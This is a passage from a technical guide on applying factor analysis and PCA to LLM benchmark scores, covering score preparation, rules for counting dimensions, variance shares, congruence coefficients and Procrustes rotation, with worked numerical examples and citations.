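- **MC1** is the share of questions on which the model gives the single best answer a higher probability than any other option.
- **MC2** is the share of the model's probability that goes to true answers, when each question comes with several true and several false ones.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two. An evaluator can also list the options with letters and count how often the model picks the right letter.

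The TruthfulQA scores in the Ruan table look like MC2 scores. Pythia-70M does no better than guessing on MMLU but scores 0.475 on TruthfulQA. A model that spread its probability evenly over true and false answers could score about that on MC2, but it would do much worse on MC1, where only one of several options is correct. HELM probably used lettered options, which could be checked against its raw prompts. If so, its scores depend partly on whether a model can match letters to answers, which many models of that period did badly.

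The choice of models matters at least as much. The Ruan table also includes the Qwen1.5 family, and there the pattern reverses.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.475 | 0.272 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.389 | 0.497 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.330 | 0.703 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.511 | 0.785 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.596 | 0.860 |

TruthfulQA and HellaSwag scores correlate at -0.99 across seven Pythia models but at 0.96 across seven Qwen1.5 models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, had already reported that larger models were less truthful in the families it tested, including GPT-3. A plausible explanation is that very small models haven't learned the misconceptions, larger ones repeat them, and newer, better-trained ones have learned to avoid them. A sample with many old models would then give TruthfulQA a weak or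 negative loading on a general factor, while a sample of newer models would give it a strong positive one.

HELM's 0.92 may also depend heavily on which models were included, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 score far above the other 27 on the reasoning factor. That gap accounts for about 83% of the variance in the reasoning scores. If the two models led by as much on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K, the correlation between the benchmarks across all 29 models would be about 0.83, even if the benchmarks were unrelated among the other 27. Model choice could therefore explain most of the 0.92. The scoring rule may have contributed by widening the gap, but separating the two effects would require scoring the same models under both rules.

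### Standardizing the columns

Ruan and colleagues centered the scores by subtracting each benchmark's mean but did not standardize them, because most were already on a 0-to-1 scale. However, scores on two benchmarks with the same possible range can have very different spreads.

Suppose two benchmarks have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 and correlate at 0.5. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.04, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. Without standardizing, the variance λ of the first component is the larger solution of

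(0.01 − λ)(0.04 − λ) = 0.01²

which is 0.043. The total variance is 0.05, so the component's share is 86%.

| | Standardized | Only centered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the first component | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.29 and 0.96 |
| Share of variance | 75% | 86% |
| Component's correlation with each benchmark | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0.60 and 0.99 |

Without standardization, the first component is almost identical to the second benchmark, yet it accounts for a larger share of the variance than the standardized component does. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 80% of the variance without standardization and 50% with it.

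Real benchmarks differ even more. In Ilić and Gignac's table, the standard deviations range from 11 points for elementary maths questions to 31 for US history, so history has about eight times the variance. In the Ruan table, scores range from 0.32 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA and from 0.27 to 0.89 on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA therefore had little influence on the components, and standardizing the scores would probably have lowered the first component's share of the variance, which was nearly 80%.

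Standardizing has a drawback when nearly every model is guessing on a benchmark. The small variance in scores is then mostly noise, and dividing by the standard deviation gives that noise as much weight as real differences on other benchmarks. For comparing suites, it is reasonable to remove such benchmarks first and then standardize the rest. The analyst should also publish the standard deviations so that others can run the comparison with and without standardizing.

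### Missing scores

The simplest way to deal with missing scores is to drop incomplete rows. Kearns removed 181 of 4,576 models from the second leaderboard, after finding no link between missing scores and a model's size, release date or performance. Dropping rows loses more of the data when an analyst combines sources. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* matched the same leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and was left with 38 complete rows.

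Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells in their table had scores. They dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. The blocks with no missing scores were small, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on thirteen. In the six-model block, two components explained 96% of the variance. But six models can produce at most five components, so the first two would have explained at least 40% whatever the scores were.

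The gaps in the score tables aren't random, because developers tend to report popular benchmarks and newer models have scores on newer suites. If no model has scores on both benchmarks in a pair, the data contain no direct evidence of how the two correlate.

The alternative is imputation, or filling the gaps with estimates. Ruan and colleagues first filled each gap with the benchmark's average. They then ran PCA and replaced the filled values with the first component's predictions, repeating these two steps until the values stopped changing. This method assumes that a model's missing score matches its general level. In the invented table from the first section, model B, which is relatively strong at maths, scores 39 on Reading. If that score were missing, the same procedure on standardized columns would fill in about 57. B's scores would look more even, and the first component's share of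 the variance would rise from 70% to 71%.

Less than 1% of the scores in the Ruan table were missing, so imputation can't have changed much, but it could determine the result in a table that is three-quarters empty. An analyst who fills the gaps with a two-factor method can't then use the completed table to count the dimensions, because the method imposes two. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this problem by hiding known scores and finding the number of factors that best predicted them, which was two. They also checked the first component against the original scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it.

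### Floors, ceilings and the logit transformation

Many benchmarks can only distinguish models within a certain range of ability. Ruan and colleagues found that weak models score at about chance level on MMLU and GSM8K, while strong ones bunch together near the top of HellaSwag and Winogrande. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives this bunching and signs of contamination as reasons for replacing the first leaderboard.

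Floors and ceilings can create extra dimensions. Here are invented scores for five models that differ in a single ability.

| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 50 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Hard benchmark | 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 65 |

Ability completely determines both scores, but their correlation is only 0.56. With several easy and several hard benchmarks, factor analysis could produce a separate factor for each group. An analyst might name the second factor "reasoning" when it only reflects difficulty. HELM's reasoning factor may also partly reflect difficulty, given the lead of the two davinci models.

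A common remedy is the logit transformation, which stretches the scale near the floor and ceiling. Kearns used a version that also corrects for guessing:

transformed score = log[(p − c) / (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options. With c at 0.25, raising p from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.27 to the transformed score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.77.

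Kearns tried this with 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, using five factors in both analyses. With raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the question sets shared. After the transformation, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Two teams could therefore use the same models and questions and still disagree about whether one general factor dominates. These shares also depend on how the factors are rotated, so they don't prove on their own that the transformation revealed separate abilities.

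The choice of transformation matters less for forecasting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared seven ways of preparing scores, including leaving them unchanged. Two factors predicted best with both raw and logit scores, and the best method for raw scores had nearly the same error as the best method for logit scores.

The transformation also magnifies noise near the floor. On a four-option test with 250 questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The difference between 26% and 30% becomes 1.66 on the transformed scale, almost as much as the 2.0 between 60% and 90%. Below 25%, the logarithm is undefined, so the analyst has to raise the score to some minimum or drop it. The choice of minimum can turn weak models into extreme outliers.

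Some published scores already include a correction for guessing. In the forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reports getting 18.61 for Llama 2 7B on MMLU-Pro, where the leaderboard shows 9.57. Subtracting 10 points for guessing and dividing by 0.9 converts 18.61 to 9.57. Applying this correction to every model leaves correlations unchanged, but mixing corrected and uncorrected scores in one column creates false differences between models. Analysts also have to reverse measures on which lower is better, such as HELM's measure of text prediction, or the resulting negative correlations will obscure the positive manifold.

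### Averages and subtasks

The leaderboard's MMLU score is a plain average of the subject scores, as a member of its team explains in *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023). Ruan and colleagues used that single average, while Ilić and Gignac made nine of the twelve columns in their score table from MMLU. Ilić and Gignac's general factor therefore depends much more on what MMLU subjects have in common.

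Averaging can hide differences that a factor analysis is meant to find. The correlations between Kearns's 19 sets of questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, but the leaderboard combines them into one score. But splitting a benchmark makes each score noisier. Two of Ilić and Gignac's maths scores, based on 51 and 29 questions, had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.72, where 1 would mean no noise. Even if both measured the same ability, their expected correlation would be only √(0.74 × 0.72), or 0.73. The observed correlation was 0.56, which suggests about 0.77 without the noise.

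Splitting can also create a factor from nearly identical columns. The leaderboard reports two BIG-Bench Hard tasks at three difficulty levels each, so Kearns merged the levels back into one score per task. Otherwise, each task would have contributed three similar columns and perhaps its own factor.

Ilić and Gignac removed some individual questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This makes a test more consistent, but they chose the questions using the same models they later analyzed. A replication should reuse their list of questions or choose questions using other models.

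### What to fix in advance and report

An analyst comparing two suites should make these decisions before looking at any loadings:

1. **Models:** the exact versions, and the rule for excluding any. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* advises ignoring entries that users have flagged, for example.
2. **Measurements:** the software version, prompt format, scoring rule and download date for each benchmark, and which benchmarks the suites share.
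3. **Columns:** which subtasks to average, merge or keep separate.
4. **Floors and ceilings:** when a benchmark has too many models near either end to keep, and what to do with scores below guessing.
5. **Scale:** whether to transform the scores, and whether to standardize them afterwards.
6. **Missing scores:** how many to allow per model and per benchmark, and whether to drop or fill the rest.

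The report should include the original scores and the final tables, with imputed cells marked. It should also show how much the result depends on debatable choices. Four choices (averaging or splitting, raw or logit scores, standardizing or not, and dropping or filling gaps) give sixteen versions of each suite's table. An analyst who could pick a different version for each suite would have 256 pairs to choose from, and some might agree by luck. It is safer to prepare both suites the same way and publish the results for all sixteen versions.

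## Deciding how many dimensions a suite has

Once the score table is ready, the analyst has to decide how many dimensions to keep. There are several rules for this, and they often give different results. Two teams that use different rules can report different numbers of dimensions even if their suites have the same structure.

### Eigenvalues, scree plots and the Kaiser rule

Most rules start from the eigenvalues of the correlation table. If the scores are standardized, these are the variances of the principal components, listed from largest to smallest. They add up to the number of benchmarks, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 has the same variance as a single benchmark. For the six-model table in the first section, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

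A scree plot is a graph of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The line usually falls steeply and then levels off, and the analyst keeps the components before the bend. But people see the bend in different places, and some plots have two bends. Burnell and colleagues thought their plot suggested three or four factors.

The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should summarize more than one benchmark's worth of variance. It can err in both directions. In the six-model table it keeps one component, although one factor can't reproduce the correlations and two can. In larger tables it tends to keep too many, because noise alone produces eigenvalues above 1. For random numbers with n models and p benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

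(1 + √(p/n))²

With 29 models and 27 benchmarks, as in the HELM analysis, noise alone can produce correlation-matrix eigenvalues of up to about 3.9. Around ten of the 27 eigenvalues would exceed 1, so the Kaiser rule, which keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, would keep about ten dimensions even if the scores were pure noise.

### Parallel analysis

Horn's parallel analysis, which dates from 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff of 1 with the eigenvalues that noise would produce. The simplest version works as follows:

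1. Generate a table of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, and calculate its eigenvalues.
2. Repeat this many times, typically 500 or 1,000.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, then of the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep the first real dimension if its eigenvalue is above the first threshold, then check the second, and stop at the first failure.

The thresholds depend only on the size of the table. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and got thresholds of 1.79 and 1.57 for the first two positions. The same thresholds apply to an invented table of that size.

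| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented eigenvalue | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Kaiser rule | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Parallel analysis, 96 models | Keep | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The Kaiser rule gives three dimensions, because three eigenvalues are above 1. Parallel analysis gives one, because the second eigenvalue, 1.4, is below the 1.57 obtained from random data. The scree plot could support either answer, since the eigenvalues drop sharply after the first and less sharply after the third.

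If the same eigenvalues came from 2,000 models, the largest random eigenvalue would be only about 1.16, so parallel analysis would also keep three dimensions. The correlations between benchmarks would be the same, but there would be more evidence that the second and third dimensions aren't noise. Finding only one factor with 96 models therefore doesn't mean that the other dimensions are absent.

Parallel analysis also tends to miss narrower dimensions when there is a strong general factor, because the random tables used for comparison have no such factor limiting their second eigenvalue. In Zhu's real table, the eigenvalues add up to 12 and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed 64% of that to pass the threshold of 1.57, but it was 0.91.

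A different version, used in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), first removes the variance estimated to be unique to each column from both the real and the random correlation tables, leaving only shared variance. It often keeps more dimensions than the PCA version. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), it gave three factors for a table of eight safety measures, while the PCA version gave two. The researchers concluded only that there were at least two, which seems right.

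Holm, Hansen and Nielsen compared the Kaiser rule with parallel analysis on five suites in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how well models handle Danish. The rules agreed on three suites, but on the Open LLM Leaderboard and a set of Danish benchmarks, the Kaiser rule gave one factor and parallel analysis gave two. This could not happen if both rules used ordinary eigenvalues, because the second eigenvalue from random data is above 1 in tables of these sizes. At least one of the rules must have used eigenvalues with the uniqueness removed, so the term "parallel analysis" does not fully specify the method.

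With enough data, parallel analysis can pick up real but trivial overlaps. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), parallel analysis found 19 factors in models' answers to a questionnaire. Most were small and reflected the method of questioning, so the researchers dropped their planned rule and chose five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine. They disclosed the change, but the choice of five still depended partly on their judgment.

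### Fit indices and the Hull method

An analyst can also fit models with one factor, two factors and so on, and stop when the fit is good enough. The number of factors then depends on which fit index the analyst uses. In the table of safety measures, CFI reached its usual threshold with three factors, while RMSEA never reached its own. The table has only eight columns, which limits this test. A three-factor model leaves seven degrees of freedom, and a four-factor model leaves two.

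The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. It indicated four factors for Zhu's table, while the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both indicated one. Zhu explains that when benchmarks correlate this strongly, a factor can improve the fit while accounting for very little shared variance.

The Hull method looks for the number of factors beyond which adding more improves fit too little to justify the degrees of freedom they use up. Burnell and colleagues measured fit as 1 − RMSEA. The example below applies the method to the invented table of 12 benchmarks, using invented fit values.

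| Factors | Degrees of freedom | Fit | Gain in fit per degree of freedom | This gain ÷ the next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 0.690 | | |
| 1 | 54 | 0.830 | 0.0117 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.890 | 0.0055 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.940 | 0.0050 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.945 | 0.0006 | |

The method first discards any solution that falls below a line joining two others on a graph of fit against degrees of freedom. From those left, it picks the solution with the highest ratio in the last column, which here has three factors. Parallel analysis of the same table gave one factor.

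A high ratio only shows that the next factor adds little. It doesn't show that the chosen model fits. The Hull method chose three factors for HELM even though the RMSEA was 0.26, far above the usual limits. (Kearns writes that Burnell and colleagues used parallel analysis, but their appendix describes the scree plot and the Hull method.)

### Predicting held-out scores

If a dimension is real, it should help predict scores that weren't used to find it. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factor scores. Zhu estimated the factors on four fifths of the models and predicted scores for the remaining fifth, repeating this until every model had been in the test group.

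Zhu was mainly interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. The average explained 77% of the variance in these scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055). Any number of factors from two to five predicted the scores better than the average did. So the same table has one dimension according to parallel analysis but more than one when judged by prediction.

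The gain came from linear prediction methods. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the factors. A dimension can also improve prediction without being a capability. Zhu's table includes two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and a factor that captures their overlap will help predict either one. Zhu acknowledges that removing all four work benchmarks at once would be a stronger test.

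Someone comparing two suites should choose a rule in advance and apply it to both, with the same number of models. Showing the results with one more and one fewer dimension also helps, because the count changes easily.

### Comparing shares of variance

Papers often report the percentage of variance that the first dimension "explains", but this can be a percentage of different totals. PCA uses all the variance, while some factor analyses use only the variance that benchmarks share. Leaving out the variance a benchmark doesn't share with the others makes the total smaller and the percentage higher.

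Holm and colleagues found that the first principal component explained 75% of the variance in their eight Danish benchmarks, but they wrote in the abstract that one factor explains 95%. The eigenvalues of their two factors were 5.9 and 0.3. Dividing 5.9 by the number of benchmarks gives 74%, and dividing it by 6.2, the sum of the two eigenvalues, gives 95%.

Zhu's table can produce four different figures.

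| What the figure measures | First dimension's share |
|---|---|
| First component, out of all variance | 79.4% |
| First of three factors, out of all variance | 64.9% |
| First of three factors, out of shared variance | 74.5% |
| Only factor in a one-factor model, out of shared variance | 100% |

The last figure is 100% by definition. With one factor, all the shared variance belongs to it, however weak it is.

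The number of benchmarks matters too. Suppose that p benchmarks all correlate equally at r. The first component weights them equally, so its variance is 1 + (p − 1)r, and its share of the total is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

| Correlation between benchmarks | 4 benchmarks | 12 benchmarks | 27 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 36% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 81% |

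As p grows, the share falls towards r. Having few benchmarks therefore makes the first component look stronger, especially when correlations are modest. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explains 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. Equal correlations of 0.875 would also give 90%. The average correlation is a better starting point than the share for comparing suites, because it doesn't depend on p in this way.

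Oblique rotation causes a further problem because it lets factors correlate. Correlated factors share some of the variance, so the usual calculation (adding up squared loadings) no longer gives each factor a separate share. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives this warning with its percentages of variance. Papers should state the total used as the denominator, the number of factors and the rotation.

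### How many models are enough?

The number of people needed for a factor analysis depends on how much of each test's variance the factors explain (its communality) and how many tests measure each factor. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman, Zhang and Hong (1999) drew simulated samples from populations with known factors and found that no single ratio of people to tests works, though textbooks used to recommend one. Well under 100 people could be enough when communalities were above 0.6 and each factor had several strong tests, but it could take several hundred when communalities were low and each factor had only a few tests.

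By that standard, HELM's small sample of 29 models seems less of a problem. The three factors explain 82% of the variance, so the average communality is about 0.8, and there are nine benchmarks per factor. But those simulations drew people independently, while many of the 29 models are versions of one another, so they provide less information than 29 unrelated models would. Two outliers also account for most of the variance in the reasoning factor.

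Even with 29 independent models, the correlations would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.73, compared with 0.44 to 0.56 for 591 models. HELM's 27 benchmarks have 351 pairwise correlations, all estimated from the same 29 models.

To repeat the analysis without the two outliers as a check, an analyst would also have to drop a benchmark or change the estimation method. Burnell and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which needs at least 28 models for 27 benchmarks, and removing the outliers leaves only 27 models.

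Loadings in an oblique solution are regression weights, not correlations, so a loading above 1 often doesn't indicate a problem. In the HELM analysis, for example, TruthfulQA has loadings of -0.15, -0.06 and 1.03. Its communality is the sum of the squared loadings plus, for each pair of factors, twice the product of the two loadings and the correlation between the factors. With the published correlations, the communality is about 0.91, which leaves a uniqueness of 0.09.

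A communality above 1, known as a Heywood case, is a warning sign because it implies negative unique variance. This can happen when the sample is too small or the analyst has extracted too many factors. A loading of 1.03 is a reason to check for a Heywood case and to look at how uncertain the loading is.

### Testing stability within one suite

Before comparing two suites, the analyst should check whether each suite's factors stay stable when the sample of models changes, for example with a bootstrap. The analyst draws models at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of the number of factors, and matches the new factors to the original ones. After a thousand or so repetitions, the analyst can see how often each number of factors came up and how much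 each loading varied.

In Zhu's three-factor solution, fitted to scores adjusted for release date, all four work benchmarks loaded at 0.50 or more on one factor. The bootstrap interval for τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, ran from 0.10 to 0.78, and the interval for GDPval, which tests professional tasks, ran from 0.44 to 0.99. These intervals are so wide that a second suite could give very different loadings without contradicting Zhu's.

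Related models can make bootstrap results seem more stable than they are, because a resample that leaves out one model may still include a near-copy of it. Drawing whole families instead of single models reduces this problem. The bootstrap also needs a reasonably large sample. A resample of HELM's 29 models would contain only about 18 different ones, too few for maximum likelihood with 27 benchmarks.

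The other standard check is to split the sample in half, analyze each half separately and compare the loadings. The analyst should keep each model family within one half and repeat this with many random splits. If a dimension doesn't appear in both halves of one suite, its absence from another suite is weak evidence that the suites measure different things.

In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) analysed answers from 5,055 models to 858 questions from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose three factors because the structure was interpretable and stayed stable across random splits of the data. Maths questions from GSM8K loaded mainly on the first factor, HellaSwag and Winogrande on the second, and TruthfulQA on the third.

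Stable factors can still reflect a benchmark's question format. If TruthfulQA has an unusual format, both halves of the data will contain it and produce the same factor. Researchers would need different benchmarks to tell whether the third factor reflects resistance to misconceptions, as Huang and Gu suggest, or something specific to TruthfulQA.

### One structure, several descriptions

Even after settling the number of factors, analysts can arrange them differently. In the six-model table, benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.5. Here are four ways to describe that pattern:

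- **A single general factor.** All four benchmarks load at 0.77. This implies that every correlation is 0.6, which is too low for some pairs and too high for others.
- **Correlated factors.** This is the oblique solution from the first section, with loadings of 0.89 on a maths or a language factor and a correlation of 0.63 between the two.
- **A hierarchical model.** A general factor sits above the maths and language factors and explains why they correlate. If it affects both equally, each loads on it at √0.625, or 0.79.
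- **A bifactor model.** Every benchmark loads directly on the general factor at 0.71 and on its own maths or language factor at 0.55, and none of the factors correlate.

The last three reproduce the correlations exactly. In the bifactor model, for example, the correlation between Arithmetic and Algebra is 0.71² + 0.55², or 0.8, while the correlation between Arithmetic and Reading is only 0.71², or 0.5.

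The size of the general factor depends on the description. It accounts for 60% of the total variance in the first description, 50% in the bifactor model, and 65% in the unrotated solution from the first section.

With more benchmarks, the data can sometimes favor one arrangement. In a hierarchical model, general ability affects maths benchmarks only through the maths factor, so the ratio of general to maths-specific loadings must be the same for all of them. A bifactor model lets this ratio vary. For example, one maths benchmark could have a general loading of 0.8 and a maths-specific loading of 0.3, while another has 0.4 and 0.6. Because of this flexibility, a bifactor model always fits at least as well, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence for it. This is a reason for caution about the bifactor model that Ilić and Gignac chose after simpler ones had failed.

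Some researchers choose this kind of model because it predicts well. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 language models on 163 tasks. In their statistical model, every question loads on a general factor and can also load on several narrower factors rather than exactly one. Their method used a new language model's answers to 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error below seven percentage points. It did better than a version with a single ability. This supports using more than one dimension for prediction, though a model with correlated factors might predict equally well.

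Zhu's date-adjusted factors can also be interpreted in more than one way. The first covers work with tools, the second academic knowledge, and the third physics and hard reasoning. The third correlates at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second, so Zhu treats the three as refinements of one dominant dimension. Another analyst could report the same loadings as three distinct but related abilities. Anyone comparing these factors with a bifactor result from another suite would first have to convert both to the same form.

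## Measuring whether two suites share a dimension

Suppose an analyst has found three dimensions in each of two suites. The ways the analyst can compare these dimensions depend on what the suites have in common.

| What the suites share | What the analyst can compare |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The loadings of the shared benchmarks |
| Models | The factor scores of the shared models |
| Neither | Only the names of the dimensions |

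Similar names are weak evidence that two components measure the same thing. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated Ruan and colleagues' PCA with 32 benchmarks. The first five components accounted for about 97% of the variance, but the researchers couldn't label them by subject as clearly as Ruan's team had labelled theirs. The fourth seemed to combine maths and coding. Ruan's second component also emphasizes maths and coding, but the two may still differ.

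### The congruence coefficient

For suites that share benchmarks, the usual measure is the congruence coefficient, or Tucker's φ. If x is a benchmark's loading in one suite and y is its loading in the other, then

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where the sums run over the shared benchmarks. Cyril Burt introduced the measure in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker later popularized it, according to Wikipedia's *Congruence coefficient*. It is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of loadings. A φ of 1 means that one column is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 means that the columns are at right angles.

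A common convention treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and 0.95 or more as equality. It comes from a study that asked people who use factor analysis to judge how similar various factors were. Other cutoffs range from 0.80 to 0.95, and *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes them as mostly rules of thumb.

The main weakness of φ is that it can be high merely because all the loadings are positive. Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one suite, and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other. Then Σxy is 2.20, while Σx² and Σy² are both 2.30, so φ is 0.96. By the convention these factors count as equal, yet the benchmark that depends most on the factor in one suite depends least on it in the other. An ordinary correlation, which subtracts the mean from each set of loadings first, would be -1.

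A strong general factor makes a high φ almost automatic. If every loading in both suites lies between two positive values, a and b, φ can't be lower than 2ab / (a² + b²). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, with all loadings above 0.76. If the same ten benchmarks also had loadings above 0.76 in a second suite, φ would be at least 0.96, regardless of which benchmarks loaded highest. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the five benchmarks' weights on the first component range from 0.44 to 0.46. Two components with weights in that range would have a φ of at least 0.999.

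φ can also be high when the loading of one benchmark changes a lot. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a single factor to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, once with raw scores and once with scores corrected for guessing. The correction lowered the loading of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.85 to 0.65, so the share of GPQA's variance explained by the factor fell from 71% to 43%. But φ between the two sets of six loadings is 0.99.

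Because of these problems, an analyst should publish the loadings themselves, along with φ and the ordinary correlation between the columns.

### Four benchmarks in HELM and the leaderboard

HELM shares four benchmarks with the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard: MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Burnell and colleagues published loadings for all four in HELM. Ilić and Gignac analyzed the leaderboard, but they left out TruthfulQA and split MMLU into nine scores, so their loadings can't be matched to HELM's. Federiakin, however, fitted one factor to the leaderboard's six benchmarks, using 3,792 models.

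| Benchmark | HELM reasoning | HELM comprehension | Leaderboard general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.03 | -0.15 | 0.65 |
| HellaSwag | -0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

For reasoning, Σxy is 1.93, Σx² is 2.39 and Σy² is 2.68, so φ is 0.76. For comprehension, φ is 0.71. By the usual convention, both values are too low for the leaderboard's general factor to count as a match for either.

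This comparison isn't quite fair, though. With a single factor, a loading is also the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. HELM's loadings are weights from an oblique rotation, so to get the correlation between MMLU and reasoning, we have to add the indirect links through comprehension and language modelling:

0.64 + (0.51 × 0.45) + (0.22 × -0.13) = 0.84

Here 0.51 and 0.22 are the reasoning factor's correlations with the other two factors, and 0.45 and -0.13 are MMLU's loadings on those two factors. The same calculation gives correlations with reasoning of 0.98 for GSM8K, 0.94 for TruthfulQA and 0.46 for HellaSwag. The correlations with comprehension, in table order, are 0.72, 0.54, 0.35 and 0.95.

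The next table compares these with the leaderboard's general factor. Its first row is for an analyst who doesn't have the leaderboard's loadings and assumes they are all equal.

| Comparison | Reasoning | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| φ, HELM loadings and a flat general factor | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| φ, HELM loadings and leaderboard loadings | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| φ, HELM correlations and leaderboard loadings | 0.93 | 0.98 |
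| Ordinary correlation between the columns in the third row | -0.73 | 0.94 |

The third row is the fairest use of φ, and there both HELM factors look similar to the general factor. The last row distinguishes them, because GSM8K and TruthfulQA have the lowest loadings on the leaderboard's general factor and the lowest correlations with HELM's comprehension factor, but the highest with its reasoning factor. On these four benchmarks, the general factor looks more like comprehension than reasoning.

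However, four benchmarks are too few to support strong conclusions. Removing HellaSwag raises the φ for reasoning in the second row from 0.76 to 0.95. The two sets of loadings also come from very different models, and TruthfulQA was probably scored differently in each.

Another limitation is that a single factor fits the leaderboard poorly. Federiakin's one-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.30, far above the usual limits. When Federiakin allowed two pairs of errors to correlate, the correlation was -0.56 for HellaSwag and TruthfulQA and 0.40 for MMLU and GSM8K. HELM's factors also separate HellaSwag from TruthfulQA and put MMLU closer to GSM8K, so the leaderboard may contain a second dimension like one of HELM's. But the two dimensions may differ in detail, because GSM8K and TruthfulQA both load on HELM's reasoning factor, whereas Huang and Gu found them on separate factors when they analyzed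 the leaderboard's individual questions.

### Matching and rotating factors

When each suite has several factors, the analyst has to decide which ones to pair. The order of the factors is arbitrary. Their signs are too, since reversing the sign of every loading and score on a factor changes nothing else. Software can search for the best pairing. The CONGRUENCE function documented on Quantargo, for example, tries to find the order and signs that give the highest agreement, without changing the size of any loading.

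An analyst can put three factors in six orders and give them eight combinations of signs, which makes 48 arrangements. Picking the best of the 48 raises φ even if the factors are unrelated. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, ran simulations to find what values of φ to expect when matched factors resemble each other only by chance.

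Reordering doesn't help if two teams chose different axes. Suppose one team uses the original axes of the invented table from the first section, and the other rotates them by 45 degrees. The φ between the first team's general factor and the second team's maths factor is 0.90, but the φ between the first team's contrast of maths with language and the second team's language factor is only -0.43.

Procrustes rotation solves this problem by turning one set of axes to fit the other as closely as possible. The name comes from a robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. If **A** and **B** are the two tables of loadings, with the shared benchmarks in the same order, the method works as follows:

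1. Multiply the transpose of **A** by **B**.
2. Split the result into **USVᵀ** using a singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (the rotations may include reflections).
3. Drop the stretch and rotate **A** by **T = UVᵀ**.

The resulting table, **AT**, has the smallest possible sum of squared differences from **B**. In the invented example, **T** turns the axes by 45 degrees, and both pairs of factors then have a φ of 1.

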